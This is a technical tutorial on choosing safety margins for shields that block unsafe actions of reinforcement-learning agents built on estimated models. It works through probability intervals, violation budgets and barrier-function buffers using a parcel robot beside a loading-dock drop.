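# Choosing safety margins for shields built on uncertain models

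## What a shield does, and where a margin enters

A shield is a component that checks each action a learning agent proposes and blocks or replaces those that a model of the environment predicts to be unsafe. Control engineers call it a safety filter. Most work on shielding is in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and so has to try actions whose consequences it does not yet know.

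A shield often relies on a model estimated from data, and such a model is partly wrong. A safety margin is extra strictness that designers add so that the shield still protects the system when its model is wrong by some amount. The margin must be large enough to prevent accidents but small enough to let the agent do its job.

### The agent, the model and the shield

For example, a robot might carry parcels across a loading dock with a drop along one side. The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability for each possible next state. Here the states are the floor cells where the robot can stand, plus one state for having fallen. In a cell beside the drop, the robot can drive forward along the edge, which is the shortest way to the lorry, or turn inward. Driving forward takes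 it over the edge with probability q and otherwise to the next edge cell. Turning inward always succeeds. The states that the robot must never enter form the unsafe set, which here contains only the fallen state.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives a common rule under which an action counts as safe if its risk is at most some threshold p, the risk limit. An action's risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The calculation works backwards from the unsafe set. The fallen state has risk 1. The risk of an action is the average of the risks of its possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and the risk of any other state is that of its safest action. An edge cell therefore has risk 0, since the robot can always turn inward,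 and driving forward has risk q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. With a risk limit of 20%, the shield allows driving forward if q is at most 20%.

This rule limits the risk of each decision, but the risk of the whole trip can be much larger. If q is 10%, driving forward passes the check in every edge cell, and a robot that does so five times falls with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The model in this example is correct, so a margin for model error would not help. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both bound the total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Shields that bound the total need to account for the risk already taken. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) defines p as a limit on the probability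 of ever reaching an unsafe state, and attaches to each state the amount of risk the agent may still take. Anyone judging a margin should first find out whether the limit applies to the risk of each decision or to the total risk.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield masks the unsafe actions, so the agent picks only from the allowed ones. A post-shield lets the agent pick any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues note that masking is easy with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. They also note that replacement works with almost any algorithm but can interfere with learning unless the algorithm assigns the reward to the action the robot carried out.

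When a shield refuses an action, in many systems a backup policy takes over, such as a controller that brakes. The refusal protects the robot only if the backup works from the robot's current state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines a state as recoverable if the backup, started there, avoids failure for a set number of steps and ends in a region where it can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter accepts an action only if the next state is recoverable. If the dock robot is heading for the drop and needs two cells to stop, the shield has to act at least two cells before the edge, and an error in the modelled braking distance matters as much as an error in q.

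### What the original shields assumed

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) gave the construction that much later work builds on. The shield needs a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment, which is a simplified finite-state model that lists what may happen next, without probabilities. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment may pick any outcome the abstraction permits, and finds the states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the environment picks. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the system in these states.

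One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of the fastest inflow and no outflow would add 6 litres.

In this example, "assuming a correct model" means assuming that the abstraction covers everything the real system can do. The abstraction can otherwise be as coarse as the designer likes, and the designer need not know the inflow, only a range that contains it. In a sense, the range from 1 to 2 litres per second is already a margin. But if the pump can deliver 2.5, opening the valve at a level of 93 can bring the tank to 100.5, and the shield will allow it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a violation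 can occur only after the system has behaved in a way that the abstraction rules out. Their construction counts every such case as won by the agent, so from then on the shield does not have to block anything.

Shields with a risk limit also need the probabilities themselves. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall write that most shielding methods make the strong assumption that the designer knows the safety-relevant dynamics.

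### How an estimated model goes wrong

A designer who doesn't know the true probability would naturally use an observed frequency instead. Suppose the true risk of falling when the robot drives forward is 25%, above the limit of 20%, and the designer has 20 test runs. There is a 41% chance that the robot falls in four or fewer of them, in which case the estimate is 20% or less and the shield allows the action. A realistic model contains many such estimates. With ten such actions, each estimated independently, the chance that the shield allows at least one of them is above 99%.

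Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built on plain frequencies often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, though the shielded agents earned good rewards. Shields built on intervals around the frequencies met that level wherever they could be built. In one Pacman variant, the smallest samples left intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The measurement was coarse, with 15 evaluation episodes for each of three training runs, but the difference between the two kinds of shield was in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

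Scarce data are the most tractable source of model error, because more data cure it. Three others are harder.

The data alone cannot rule out a transition that never appears in it. If the robot completes 185 runs along the edge without a fall, the true risk of a fall may still be as high as 2% at the usual 95% confidence level, and no finite number of runs brings that figure to zero. Designers therefore rely on assumptions. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions exist but not their probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues instead assume that every transition that exists has at least some known minimum probability, so that enough samples would have revealed it.

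The state description may also omit something that affects the risk. Suppose the dock floor is wet a third of the time, and driving forward carries a risk of 45% when it is wet and 5% when it is dry. If the model records only the robot's position, the observed frequency settles at about 18%. More data narrow the interval around 18%, so the shield allows the action on a wet floor with growing statistical confidence. The same problem affects filters that work from camera images, which often rely on a world model, a learned model that compresses each image into a short numerical code (its latent) and predicts how the code will change. Mootz and colleagues point out that if a safe and an unsafe state share one code, every filter that uses only the code treats them alike. A second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but only if the camera captured it.

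Finally, conditions change. Once the tyres wear or the dock ices over, frequencies recorded in the summer describe a different MDP. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) lists changes at runtime among the ordinary sources of uncertainty, but its method, which updates the shield as the agent learns, assumes a static environment. Most statistical margins depend on some version of that assumption.

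### Four places for a margin

A designer can add strictness at four points between the data and the decision.

The simplest place to add a margin is the unsafe set. On the dock, the designer also marks the row of cells beside the drop as unsafe, so a robot that ends up one cell from where the model predicted is still on the floor. In continuous control, the margin is a distance. Mootz and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Lutkus and colleagues about barrier functions, which are functions of the state that are non-negative exactly on the set the system must stay in. According to that result, a barrier function computed on a world model's latent keeps the real system safe if it stays clear of the unsafe set by a distance proportional to the model's prediction error. The designer therefore needs a bound on that error, and the buffer takes up room everywhere, including places where the model is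 accurate.

A designer can also build a margin into the set of models considered possible, by replacing each estimated probability with an interval. This gives an interval MDP, in which the designer judges each action by the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues describe this as a game between an agent that chooses actions and an adversary that chooses probabilities. Unlike a distance buffer, this margin varies from place to place and is wider where data are scarcer. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) extends the approach to agents that cannot observe their state directly. The intervals in that paper describe how often perception errs, and the shield permits an action only if its worst-case score stays above a threshold.

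The third option is to penalize predicted uncertainty. Learned world models have no transition counts from which to compute intervals, and they can fail badly outside their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car that has to avoid two obstacles, one of which the car never enters in the training images. The world model predicts that a car driving into that obstacle will jump to a safe spot, so a filter that relies on the prediction detects no danger. The paper's remedy is to train several predictors separately, measure how much they disagree, and count disagreement above a threshold as a failure, just like a collision. Because the filter plans ahead, it also steers away from states that lead to such disagreement. The weakness of this method is that separately trained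 predictors can agree and all be wrong.

The last place a margin can enter is the refusal threshold, the number that an action's score has to clear. The designer leaves the model unchanged and requires a better score. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushes off course with a probability of 5% in each cell. They tried risk limits of 5%, 3% and 0 over 20 steps. Under the first two limits, the drone still flew between the buildings, but slightly farther from them. Under the limit of zero, it flew all the way around them and earned a lower final reward. A designer can also set the threshold from outcomes with conformal calibration, which ranks the scores of unsafe actions in held-out data and places the threshold so that few of them would pass. This bound holds even for a poor model, because the calibration data already contain the results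 of its errors. However, a shield with a poor model refuses more safe actions.

Designs often combine these. Seo and colleagues, for example, penalise uncertainty and calibrate the level at which the penalty starts. But two margins against the same error add up. A designer who widens the intervals, enlarges the unsafe set and lowers the risk limit may no longer know how much protection the shield has, or how much of it was necessary.

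### One decision, and three numbers

Brorholt and colleagues give an example that fits the dock. The data show only that the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the risk limit is 20%. A pessimistic shield, which they call robust, uses the upper end of the interval, 30%, and blocks the action. An optimistic shield uses the lower end, 10%, and allows it. The shields differ only in how they handle this uncertainty. The pessimistic shield protects the robot now, while the optimistic one lets the agent try the action and so find out whether the risk is nearer to 10% or 30%. Heck and colleagues use "pessimistic" and "optimistic" to describe what a shield assumes about the agent's behaviour on paths that it does not observe.

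The designer can compute such an interval from test runs. Suppose the robot made 185 runs along the edge of a mock-up and fell in 37 of them, a frequency of 20%. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound on how far a frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. If the designer accepts a 5% chance that the interval misses the true probability, the inequality gives an interval from 10% to 30%, which is 10 percentage points either side of the observed frequency.

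Designing a shield involves three numbers that people often confuse. The risk limit p is the largest probability of a fall that the designer accepts. It is a judgement about how bad a fall would be, so more data doesn't change it. The confidence error δ is the accepted probability that the estimated intervals fail to contain the true model. It concerns the data and doesn't depend on whether the robot moves again. The margin is the width that the designer adds around the estimate, here 10 points, and δ and the number of runs determine it. Galesloot and colleagues distinguish the three with separate symbols for the safety threshold, the confidence error and the interval size. The table shows how each one affects the decision on the dock.

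| Runs | Falls | Confidence error δ | Interval for the risk | Risk limit p | Pessimistic shield | Optimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 37 | 5% | 10–30% | 20% | blocks | allows |
| 185 | 37 | 1% | 8–32% | 20% | blocks | allows |
| 185 | 37 | 5% | 10–30% | 35% | allows | allows |
| 740 | 100 | 5% | 9–19% | 20% | allows | allows |
| 740 | 200 | 5% | 22–32% | 20% | blocks | blocks |

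Cutting the confidence error to a fifth widens the interval by only two points on each side. Four times as many runs halve the margin, which in the last two rows is enough to make the shields agree, either on allowing the action or on blocking it. The pessimistic shield blocks the action in both the first and last rows, but for different reasons. In the last row the data show that the action is too risky, while in the first the action may be acceptable but there is too little evidence to show it.

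The risk limit and the confidence error δ combine only into a bound on the overall risk before anyone has collected the data. If the interval contains the truth, an action that the pessimistic shield allows has a risk of at most 20%. If the interval misses, which happens with probability at most 5%, the risk could be as high as 100%. The overall chance that the robot falls on taking this one action is therefore at most 0.95 × 20% + 5%, or 24%. If a designer wants a risk of one in a thousand but leaves δ at 5%, the same calculation gives a bound of about 5.1%, almost all of it from the chance that the interval misses.

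### Four kinds of guarantee

Papers on shields use the word "guarantee" for at least four different statements.

A worst-case guarantee over a bounded error holds in every environment that differs from the model by no more than a stated amount. The water-tank shield has this kind of guarantee for every inflow between 1 and 2 litres per second.

A high-probability guarantee over the data means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer collects a dataset that produces a shield that meets the risk limit in the true environment every time the agent uses it. Interval MDPs give this kind of guarantee.

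An average guarantee over new cases bounds the probability that the shield accepts a new unsafe action by α, the miss rate. The probability is averaged over both the calibration data and the new case. Conformal calibration provides this guarantee if the new cases resemble the old ones.

A long-run average guarantee bounds the share of errors over a long period of use. Methods that adjust the threshold after each outcome provide this guarantee, and it can hold even when conditions change.

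These guarantees differ enough to matter on the dock. Suppose a shield guarantees a miss rate of 5% on average over new cases, and one unsafe action in ten occurs on a wet floor. The shield may accept half of all unsafe actions on wet floors and none on dry ones, and still meet its guarantee. As Mootz and colleagues stress, the bound also doesn't hold for each particular calibration set, so an unlucky designer can end up with a higher miss rate and not know it. A 5% average over time guarantees even less at any given moment, because fifty errors in a row followed by 950 correct decisions satisfy it. That may be enough for a robot that bumps into padded walls, but the designer of one that works beside a drop needs a guarantee that covers the next action, and has to supply the error bound or the data it requires.

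## Setting probability intervals from transition counts

On the dock, a single interval settled whether the robot could drive forward. A shield for a whole MDP needs an interval for every transition, and its guarantee holds only if all of them contain the true probabilities at once. Starting from recorded or simulated steps, the designer works in this order:

1. For each state and action, count how often the data contain the pair and how often each next state followed it.
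2. Divide the overall confidence error δ among all transitions in the model, so that each gets a share δ_T.
3. Turn the counts into an interval for each transition that misses the true probability with a chance of at most δ_T.
4. Compute each action's worst-case risk, which assumes the least favourable probabilities inside the intervals and an agent that acts as safely as it can after that action.
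5. Block every action whose worst-case risk exceeds the risk limit p.

Step 3 adds the margin, and δ and the counts determine its size. The designer does all this once, before the agent starts, whereas Brorholt and colleagues re-estimate the intervals while the agent learns.

### Hoeffding intervals and the union bound

Step 2 uses the union bound, under which the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the model has 1,000 transitions and the designer accepts an overall confidence error of 10%, each interval is allowed an error probability of δ_T = 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. The bound holds even when the errors are related, as they are for transitions that share the same samples.

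For step 3, Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. If the data contain an action N times, the interval extends on each side of the observed frequency by

√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ).

With δ_T = 0.0001 the logarithm is about 9.9, which gives a half-width of 0.22 after 100 samples and 0.07 after 1,000.

Solving the formula for N gives the number of samples needed for a chosen half-width η, N = ln(2/δ_T) / (2η²). This number grows slowly with the size of the model. With 10,000 transitions instead of 1,000, δ_T falls to 0.00001 and the logarithm rises from 9.9 to 12.2, so each action needs only about 23% more samples. Large models need more samples in total mainly because they have more actions to sample.

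### Clopper-Pearson intervals for rare events

Hoeffding's half-width is the same whatever the observed frequency. This makes the interval wider than necessary for rare events, whose frequencies vary little from one dataset to the next, and the probabilities that matter most for a shield are usually close to 0. The Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower in such cases because it uses the exact distribution of the count. Its upper end is the probability at which a count no higher than the observed one would have a chance of only δ_T/2. Its lower end is the probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have that same chance. Statistical libraries compute both ends from the beta distribution. When the event never occurred in N samples, the upper end is 1 − (δ_T/2)^(1/N).

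The table compares the two upper bounds for δ_T = 0.0001.

| Runs | Falls | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 22.3% | 9.4% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 7.0% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 2.2% | 0.10% |

To certify that an action's one-step risk is at most 1%, the designer needs about 49,500 runs without a fall under Hoeffding's inequality and about 990 under Clopper-Pearson. A single fall raises the Clopper-Pearson number to about 1,250. If the true risk is 0.5% and falls occur at that rate, the designer needs more than 5,000 runs under Clopper-Pearson and about 198,000 under Hoeffding. Actions that are only just acceptable need the most runs, because the number depends on the gap between the true risk and the limit.

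*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares such intervals for models of this kind. It finds that the Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower for frequencies near 0 or 1, and that the Wilson interval with continuity correction is narrower near one half. It also warns against several popular formulas whose stated confidence fails for small samples or holds only on average over possible true values. One of these is the Wald interval, whose width is proportional to √(f(1 − f)/N), where f is the observed frequency. If no falls occur in testing, the width is zero, and a designer who relies on this interval adds no safety margin.

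Meggendorfer and colleagues also show how to divide δ among fewer estimates. An action with only one possible outcome needs no estimate, and an action with two needs only one because the two probabilities sum to 1. If all 1,000 transitions belong to actions with two outcomes, 500 estimates suffice, δ_T doubles, and the Hoeffding sample requirement falls by 7%. Such reductions are small because the requirement depends on δ_T only through a logarithm.

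Skipping an estimate saves all of its samples. In the middle of the dock, every cell the robot can reach in one step has risk 0, so its moves there have risk 0 whatever their probabilities are. In the experiments of Meggendorfer and colleagues, better intervals and structural savings together cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude. A shield may gain less because it has to score every action the agent might propose, while their method estimates how well the best policy does and can ignore actions that this policy would never need.

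### Transitions that never occurred

After 1,000 runs without a fall, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 0.99%, and the same bound applies to every other next state that never appears in the data. If the designer knows nothing else about the model, the worst case includes a robot moving from the middle of the dock to the bottom of the drop in one step, with a probability of almost 1%. Data alone cannot rule out such transitions, so the designer has to assume either a known graph (a list of the transitions that exist) or a minimum probability p_min for every transition that exists.

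If the transition graph is known, the designer sets the probability of every transition outside it to exactly 0. On the dock, the possible transitions are easy to list because the robot moves at most one cell per step.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues use p_min to test whether an action could lead to a next state that has not yet occurred. They add up the lower ends of the intervals for all next states that did occur after that action. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which is too little for another transition.

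With p_min = 5% and δ_T = 0.0001, an action that has always led to the same next state passes this test after 194 runs. An action that leads to two next states equally often needs about 6,000, because the lower end of each interval is below the observed frequency and the two gaps add up. A more direct calculation shows that 240 runs are enough for either action. At most 20 transitions can each have a probability of 5% or more, so the chance that any of them stays unseen in 240 runs is at most 20 × 0.95²⁴⁰, or about 0.009%.

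If the graph is unknown, δ also has to cover more transitions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues test on a grid with 225 cells and five actions, among other environments. With a known graph, the grid has roughly 5,600 transitions, since most actions lead to at most five cells. With an unknown graph, the designer has to allow for 225 × 5 × 225, or about 253,000. By Hoeffding's formula, this raises the number of samples required by only about 30%. Justifying p_min is the hard part, because data cannot confirm it and rare faults are the most likely to violate it. A tyre that bursts once in 10,000 steps violates an assumed minimum of 5%, but a designer who never thought of burst tyres would also leave that transition out of a hand-drawn graph.

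### From intervals to worst-case risk

Robust value iteration carries out step 4. Every unsafe state has risk 1. The algorithm starts all other states at 0 and repeatedly updates them with

r(s) = min over actions a of [ max over P of Σ P(s′) r(s′) ],

where P ranges over all probability distributions that fit the intervals for s and a, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The minimum represents the agent's safest action and the maximum the least favourable model. The expression in square brackets is the worst-case risk of the action a, which the shield compares with p.

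To find the maximum, the algorithm first gives every next state the lower end of its interval. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the riskiest next state and filling each one to its upper end until the probability runs out. Suppose driving forward along the dock has three possible outcomes, including a skid that leaves the robot with a 30% risk of falling even if it does its best to recover.

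| Outcome | Risk from there | Observed frequency | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next cell | 0% | 88% | 80–95% | 80% |
| Skid | 30% | 9% | 3–15% | 14% |
| Fall | 100% | 3% | 0–6% | 6% |

The lower ends add up to 83%. Of the remaining 17 percentage points, 6 go to the fall and 11 to the skid. The worst-case risk is 6% + 14% × 30%, or 10.2%, compared with 5.7% for the observed frequencies. With a risk limit of 10%, a shield built on the frequencies allows the action, while one built on the intervals blocks it.

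Small one-step margins can add up to a large one over a long task. Suppose the robot has to cross a walkway of 50 cells with a drop on both sides, so it cannot turn inward. It has completed 1,000 test runs in each cell without a fall, which gives an upper bound of 0.99% on the risk of falling per cell. The worst-case risk for the crossing is then 1 − 0.9901⁵⁰, or about 39%, even though no fall has occurred. To certify a risk of at most 1% for the whole crossing, the designer needs about 49,300 runs without a fall in each cell, 50 times as many as for a single step. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the requirement grows with the square of the number of steps, to about 123 million runs per cell.

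The calculation is this cautious partly because it assumes the least favourable probabilities for each cell separately, so all 50 estimates are wrong in the same direction at once. A designer who assumes that all cells have the same slip probability can pool the runs, and 49,300 in total are then enough, or 986 per cell. That is a strong assumption, since one oily cell would invalidate it. Looser links between the probabilities are harder to use. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues point out that computing the best policy is NP-hard in general once the uncertain probabilities depend on each other, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

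Stopping value iteration early also underestimates the risk. After ten rounds, it includes only the falls that can happen within ten steps, so on the walkway it would give a risk of 9.4% from the first cell instead of 39%. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall note that ordinary value iteration approaches the true risk from below, and they recommend variants that also compute an upper bound. The designer can check a proposed set of risks r by applying the update to it once. If no state's value rises, r is an upper bound on the true worst-case risk, and the shield can safely use it.

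### A threshold in each state or a budget for the episode

When a shield applies the risk limit separately in each state, the total risk can grow far beyond the limit, as it did on the robot's five drives along the edge. A small example by Heck and colleagues helps compare the remedies. A task has three stages. In the first and second, the agent can choose a safe action or a risky one that fails with probability 10%. The last stage fails with probability 10% whatever the agent does. Suppose the risk limit is 20%. At the first stage, the risky action has a risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, if the agent plays safe afterwards, so the shield allows it. At the second stage, the risky action again has a risk of 19%, so the shield allows it again. An agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability 27.1%.

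Galesloot and colleagues apply the threshold separately in each state and ignore past risk to keep the computation tractable. They guarantee that, with high probability, a sufficiently safe continuation exists after every allowed action, but not that the agent will follow it. Limiting the risk of each decision limits the risk of the whole episode only weakly, to the per-decision limit times the number of decisions. To keep the risk to 1% over an episode of 50 decisions, the designer would have to set the limit in each state to 0.02%.

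Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall instead track a violation budget, the risk the agent may still take, throughout the episode. The budget starts at p. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if two conditions hold. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities and counting failure as a budget of 1, must not exceed the current budget, and each new budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from its state. Since the average budget never rises and failure counts as 1, the probability of failure over the whole episode cannot exceed p.

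In the three-stage task, an agent starts with a budget of 20%. If it takes the first risky action, its budget b for the second stage must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.2, so b is at most 11.1%. The shield then blocks the second risky action, which needs 19%, and allows the safe action, which needs 10%. If the agent had taken the safe action first, it would still have the full 20% and could take the second risky action. The rule also covers random choices, so an agent with a budget of 11.1% may take the second risky action about 12% of the time.

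Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues extend the rule to intervals by using the least favourable probabilities in the weighted average. Suppose each 10% risk in the example is known only to lie between 8% and 12%. Taking one risky action then gives a worst-case total of 1 − 0.88 × 0.88, or 22.6%. With this margin of two percentage points on each estimate, the shield no longer allows the agent to take either risky action with certainty, even though taking either one alone is within the limit at the estimated probabilities.

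With known probabilities, the budget rule allows every safe policy if its agent assigns the budgets well. This is compatible with the theorem by Heck and colleagues that no shield can both bound the total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged, because budgets give the shield information that the shields in the theorem lack. In their counterexample, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two states, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the risk limit is 50%. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one of the two states is within the limit. A shield that has only the current state and the path to it has no information about what the agent would have done after the other result. With budgets, the agent commits itself before the toss, for example by assigning 100% to one state and 0% to the other.

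If the agent cannot handle budgets, the designer has to give up some safety or some of the agent's freedom to act. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which adds up how much riskier the agent has been than the safest policy and assumes the agent would act as safely as possible on every path the shield doesn't observe. It handles the three-stage task correctly, but after the coin toss it allows the fatal action in both states. Their pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and allows the fatal action in neither state. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as a shield that accepts only the safest ones.

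They also construct shields that start strict and add permissions taken from logged behaviour, checking after each addition that the total risk stays within the limit. These shields were safe and much more permissive, but can need large logs. They also prove that updating a shield after every step can make the resulting behaviour unsafe, even if each successive shield is safe, so a designer who uses this method during operation has to wait until an episode ends before adding its permissions. All these shields assume known probabilities.

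Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, give a guarantee that covers the whole episode without keeping a running total. Their method fixes a set of allowed actions for each state. The sets are chosen so that the limit holds, for every model in the intervals, under any deterministic policy that stays within them and depends only on the current state. An optimiser finds a choice of sets that meets this condition and allows the most actions.

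Their example shows how a margin can change which action is preferred. A robot can try to reach its goal with one fast move, which has an estimated 78% chance of success, or with a safer, slower move that it has to make twice. It needs at least a 65% chance of reaching the goal. With intervals of 5 percentage points either side of each estimate, both options pass. With 10 points, the fast move still passes, with a worst case of 68%, but the slower route fails because the margin applies to each of its two moves.

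On four benchmarks, the sets of Huynh and colleagues kept between 67% and almost 100% of the available choices, while a single fixed policy kept 24% to 50%. The benchmarks varied model size but not interval width, so they don't show how many choices remain with a given amount of data. The optimiser also counts every allowed action equally, including those that don't help the agent. Computing time is hard to predict. One model with 113,000 states took three seconds, while one with 567 states took 43 minutes.

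Fixed sets are less flexible than a budget. In the three-stage task, fixed sets require the designer to decide in advance whether to permit the first risk or the second, whereas with a budget the agent can choose. Both give a guarantee over the whole episode, but a designer who can modify the agent will usually do better with the budget.

### Guarantees and tests with learned intervals

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues combine Clopper-Pearson intervals, robust value iteration and the violation budget, and prove two main results about the combination.

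The soundness theorem applies whenever the intervals contain the true model, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Every policy that obeys the shield then breaks the safety requirement with probability at most p in the true environment, both during and after training. The agent also always has a permitted choice, as long as it has obeyed the shield so far. The theorem also requires the worst-case risk from the starting state to be at most p, and no shield exists if the data are too scarce to meet this condition.

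The near-optimality theorem bounds the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy that is safe in the true environment. The loss shrinks towards zero as the intervals tighten and the computed risks become exact. How fast it shrinks depends on the slack κ, which is how far the safest policy stays below the limit in the worst case. When future rewards are discounted, one term of the bound is at least Tη/(κ + Tη) of the full range of possible returns, where η is the largest error in any action's probabilities and T is the number of steps after which rewards hardly count.

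For T = 50 and a slack of 10 points, this term falls below a tenth only when η is about 0.0002 or less. For a probability near one half, that would take tens of millions of samples per action. So although the theorem guarantees that the loss eventually vanishes, it helps little in deciding how much data to collect.

The experiments compared two kinds of interval shield with shields built on plain frequencies, which often broke the risk limit, and with one built on the true probabilities. One kind of interval shield was given the graph and the other only p_min, and both had an overall confidence error of 5%. With few samples, both were much safer than they had to be, and their agents earned less reward. As the samples increased, the rewards approached those earned with the true probabilities.

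The smallest samples were too small for an interval shield in one Pacman variant, a slippery one where one move in ten goes in an unintended direction. The worst-case risk from the start exceeded even a 50% limit, which shows how much the intervals can inflate the risk. An unknown graph raised the minimum number of samples further, because the p_min test needs enough of them to determine which transitions exist.

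Four of the six environments used a limit of 50%. The ordinary Pacman game and one version of the grid world had strict limits of 5% and 1%, respectively. The 45 evaluation episodes are too few to confirm the strict limits, because even if none had a violation, the risk could be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level. The argument for using interval shields with strict limits therefore depends on the theorem.

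For the grid with 225 cells and five actions, taking 20,000 samples of each action in each cell requires 22.5 million steps. The researchers drew these from a simulator of the same environment in which they then tested the agent. If a designer samples from a simulator of a real robot, the intervals are around the simulator's probabilities and don't account for the difference between the simulator and the robot.

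The designer can reduce the number of transitions that must be observed by leaving everything that doesn't affect safety out of the model. The Pacman game has up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost, but the coins don't influence whether the ghost catches Pacman. Without them, the shield's model has 4,624 states.

### When the dataset is fixed

Galesloot and colleagues study a harder case, in which a learning algorithm has to improve on an existing policy using only trajectories recorded from that policy. Actions that the existing policy avoided are rare in this data, so their probability intervals are wide. The shield removes unsafe actions from the existing policy and from the options that the algorithm considers.

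They tested two such algorithms with and without a shield on four benchmarks: randomly generated MDPs, a boat that has to stay close to a waterfall without going over it, the Frozen Lake grid with holes in the ice, and a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported both the average return and the average of the worst ten runs. With small datasets, the shielded versions did better on both measures, and they generally needed less data to reach a given return. The gains were usually larger in the worst runs. In the Pacman maze, the worst ten shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

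On Frozen Lake, the shielded algorithms almost never produced a policy with a negative return, which would have indicated falls into holes. But when data were scarce, their policies never reached the goal. The shield permits this, even though the safety requirement was to reach the goal without falling into a hole, because it checks whether the agent could still meet the requirement after an action. An agent can keep that possibility open forever without ever reaching the goal. With the same data, the unshielded algorithms also failed to reach the goal, and they took unsafe actions as well.

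These results are stronger evidence that the shield is useful than that its guarantee holds. The risk limit for the Pacman maze was 1%. With an overall δ of 10% split across at least 472,000 transitions, a Hoeffding half-width of one percentage point requires about 80,000 samples of an action. A small dataset therefore can't certify an action at that level unless the known graph already shows it to be harmless. When no action in a state passes, the shield falls back on those with the best worst-case scores, without certifying any of them. The theorem doesn't apply in such states because it assumes that some action always passes. Ranking the actions this way evidently helps, since the returns improve.

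Galesloot and colleagues centre their intervals on a smoothed frequency, which pulls the estimates for an action's possible outcomes towards each other. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the true probability and the plain frequency, so the stated confidence doesn't strictly carry over to these intervals when there are few samples and the smoothing is strong. A designer can keep the guarantee by centring the intervals on the plain frequency or by using Clopper-Pearson intervals.

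In some benchmarks, the return of the old policy with the shield added fell as the dataset grew. The intervals narrowed, more actions passed the fixed risk limit, and the old policy again took some of the risks that the shield had previously blocked. Galesloot and colleagues explain that they chose a limit that worked well for small datasets and used it for all sizes. The limit therefore both expressed how much risk was acceptable and compensated for the width of the intervals. A designer who sets the limit p from the harm that a failure would cause, and uses δ and the counts to account for the lack of data, doesn't have to retune p as the data grow. With a small dataset, however, that designer may find that no action passes.

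## Setting distance buffers from a bound on prediction error

Counting transitions works when a model has finitely many states. A robot that moves continuously almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the designer has no transition frequencies to put confidence intervals around. The model usually predicts a single next state instead, and the designer needs to know how far the real next state can be from the prediction. If that distance never exceeds ε, the designer can use ε to set a buffer around the unsafe set. This gives a worst-case guarantee with no confidence error, but only if ε is a true bound.

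### The tightened barrier condition

On the dock, let h be the robot's distance from the drop in metres. This is a barrier function, since it is non-negative exactly while the robot is on the floor. A common shield for continuous systems allows an action only if

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, the robot may use up a tenth of its remaining distance in each step. It may approach the drop by 10 cm from a metre away and by 1 cm from 10 cm away, and if the model is exact it never goes over. When the agent proposes an action that fails the test, the shield replaces it with the closest one that passes.

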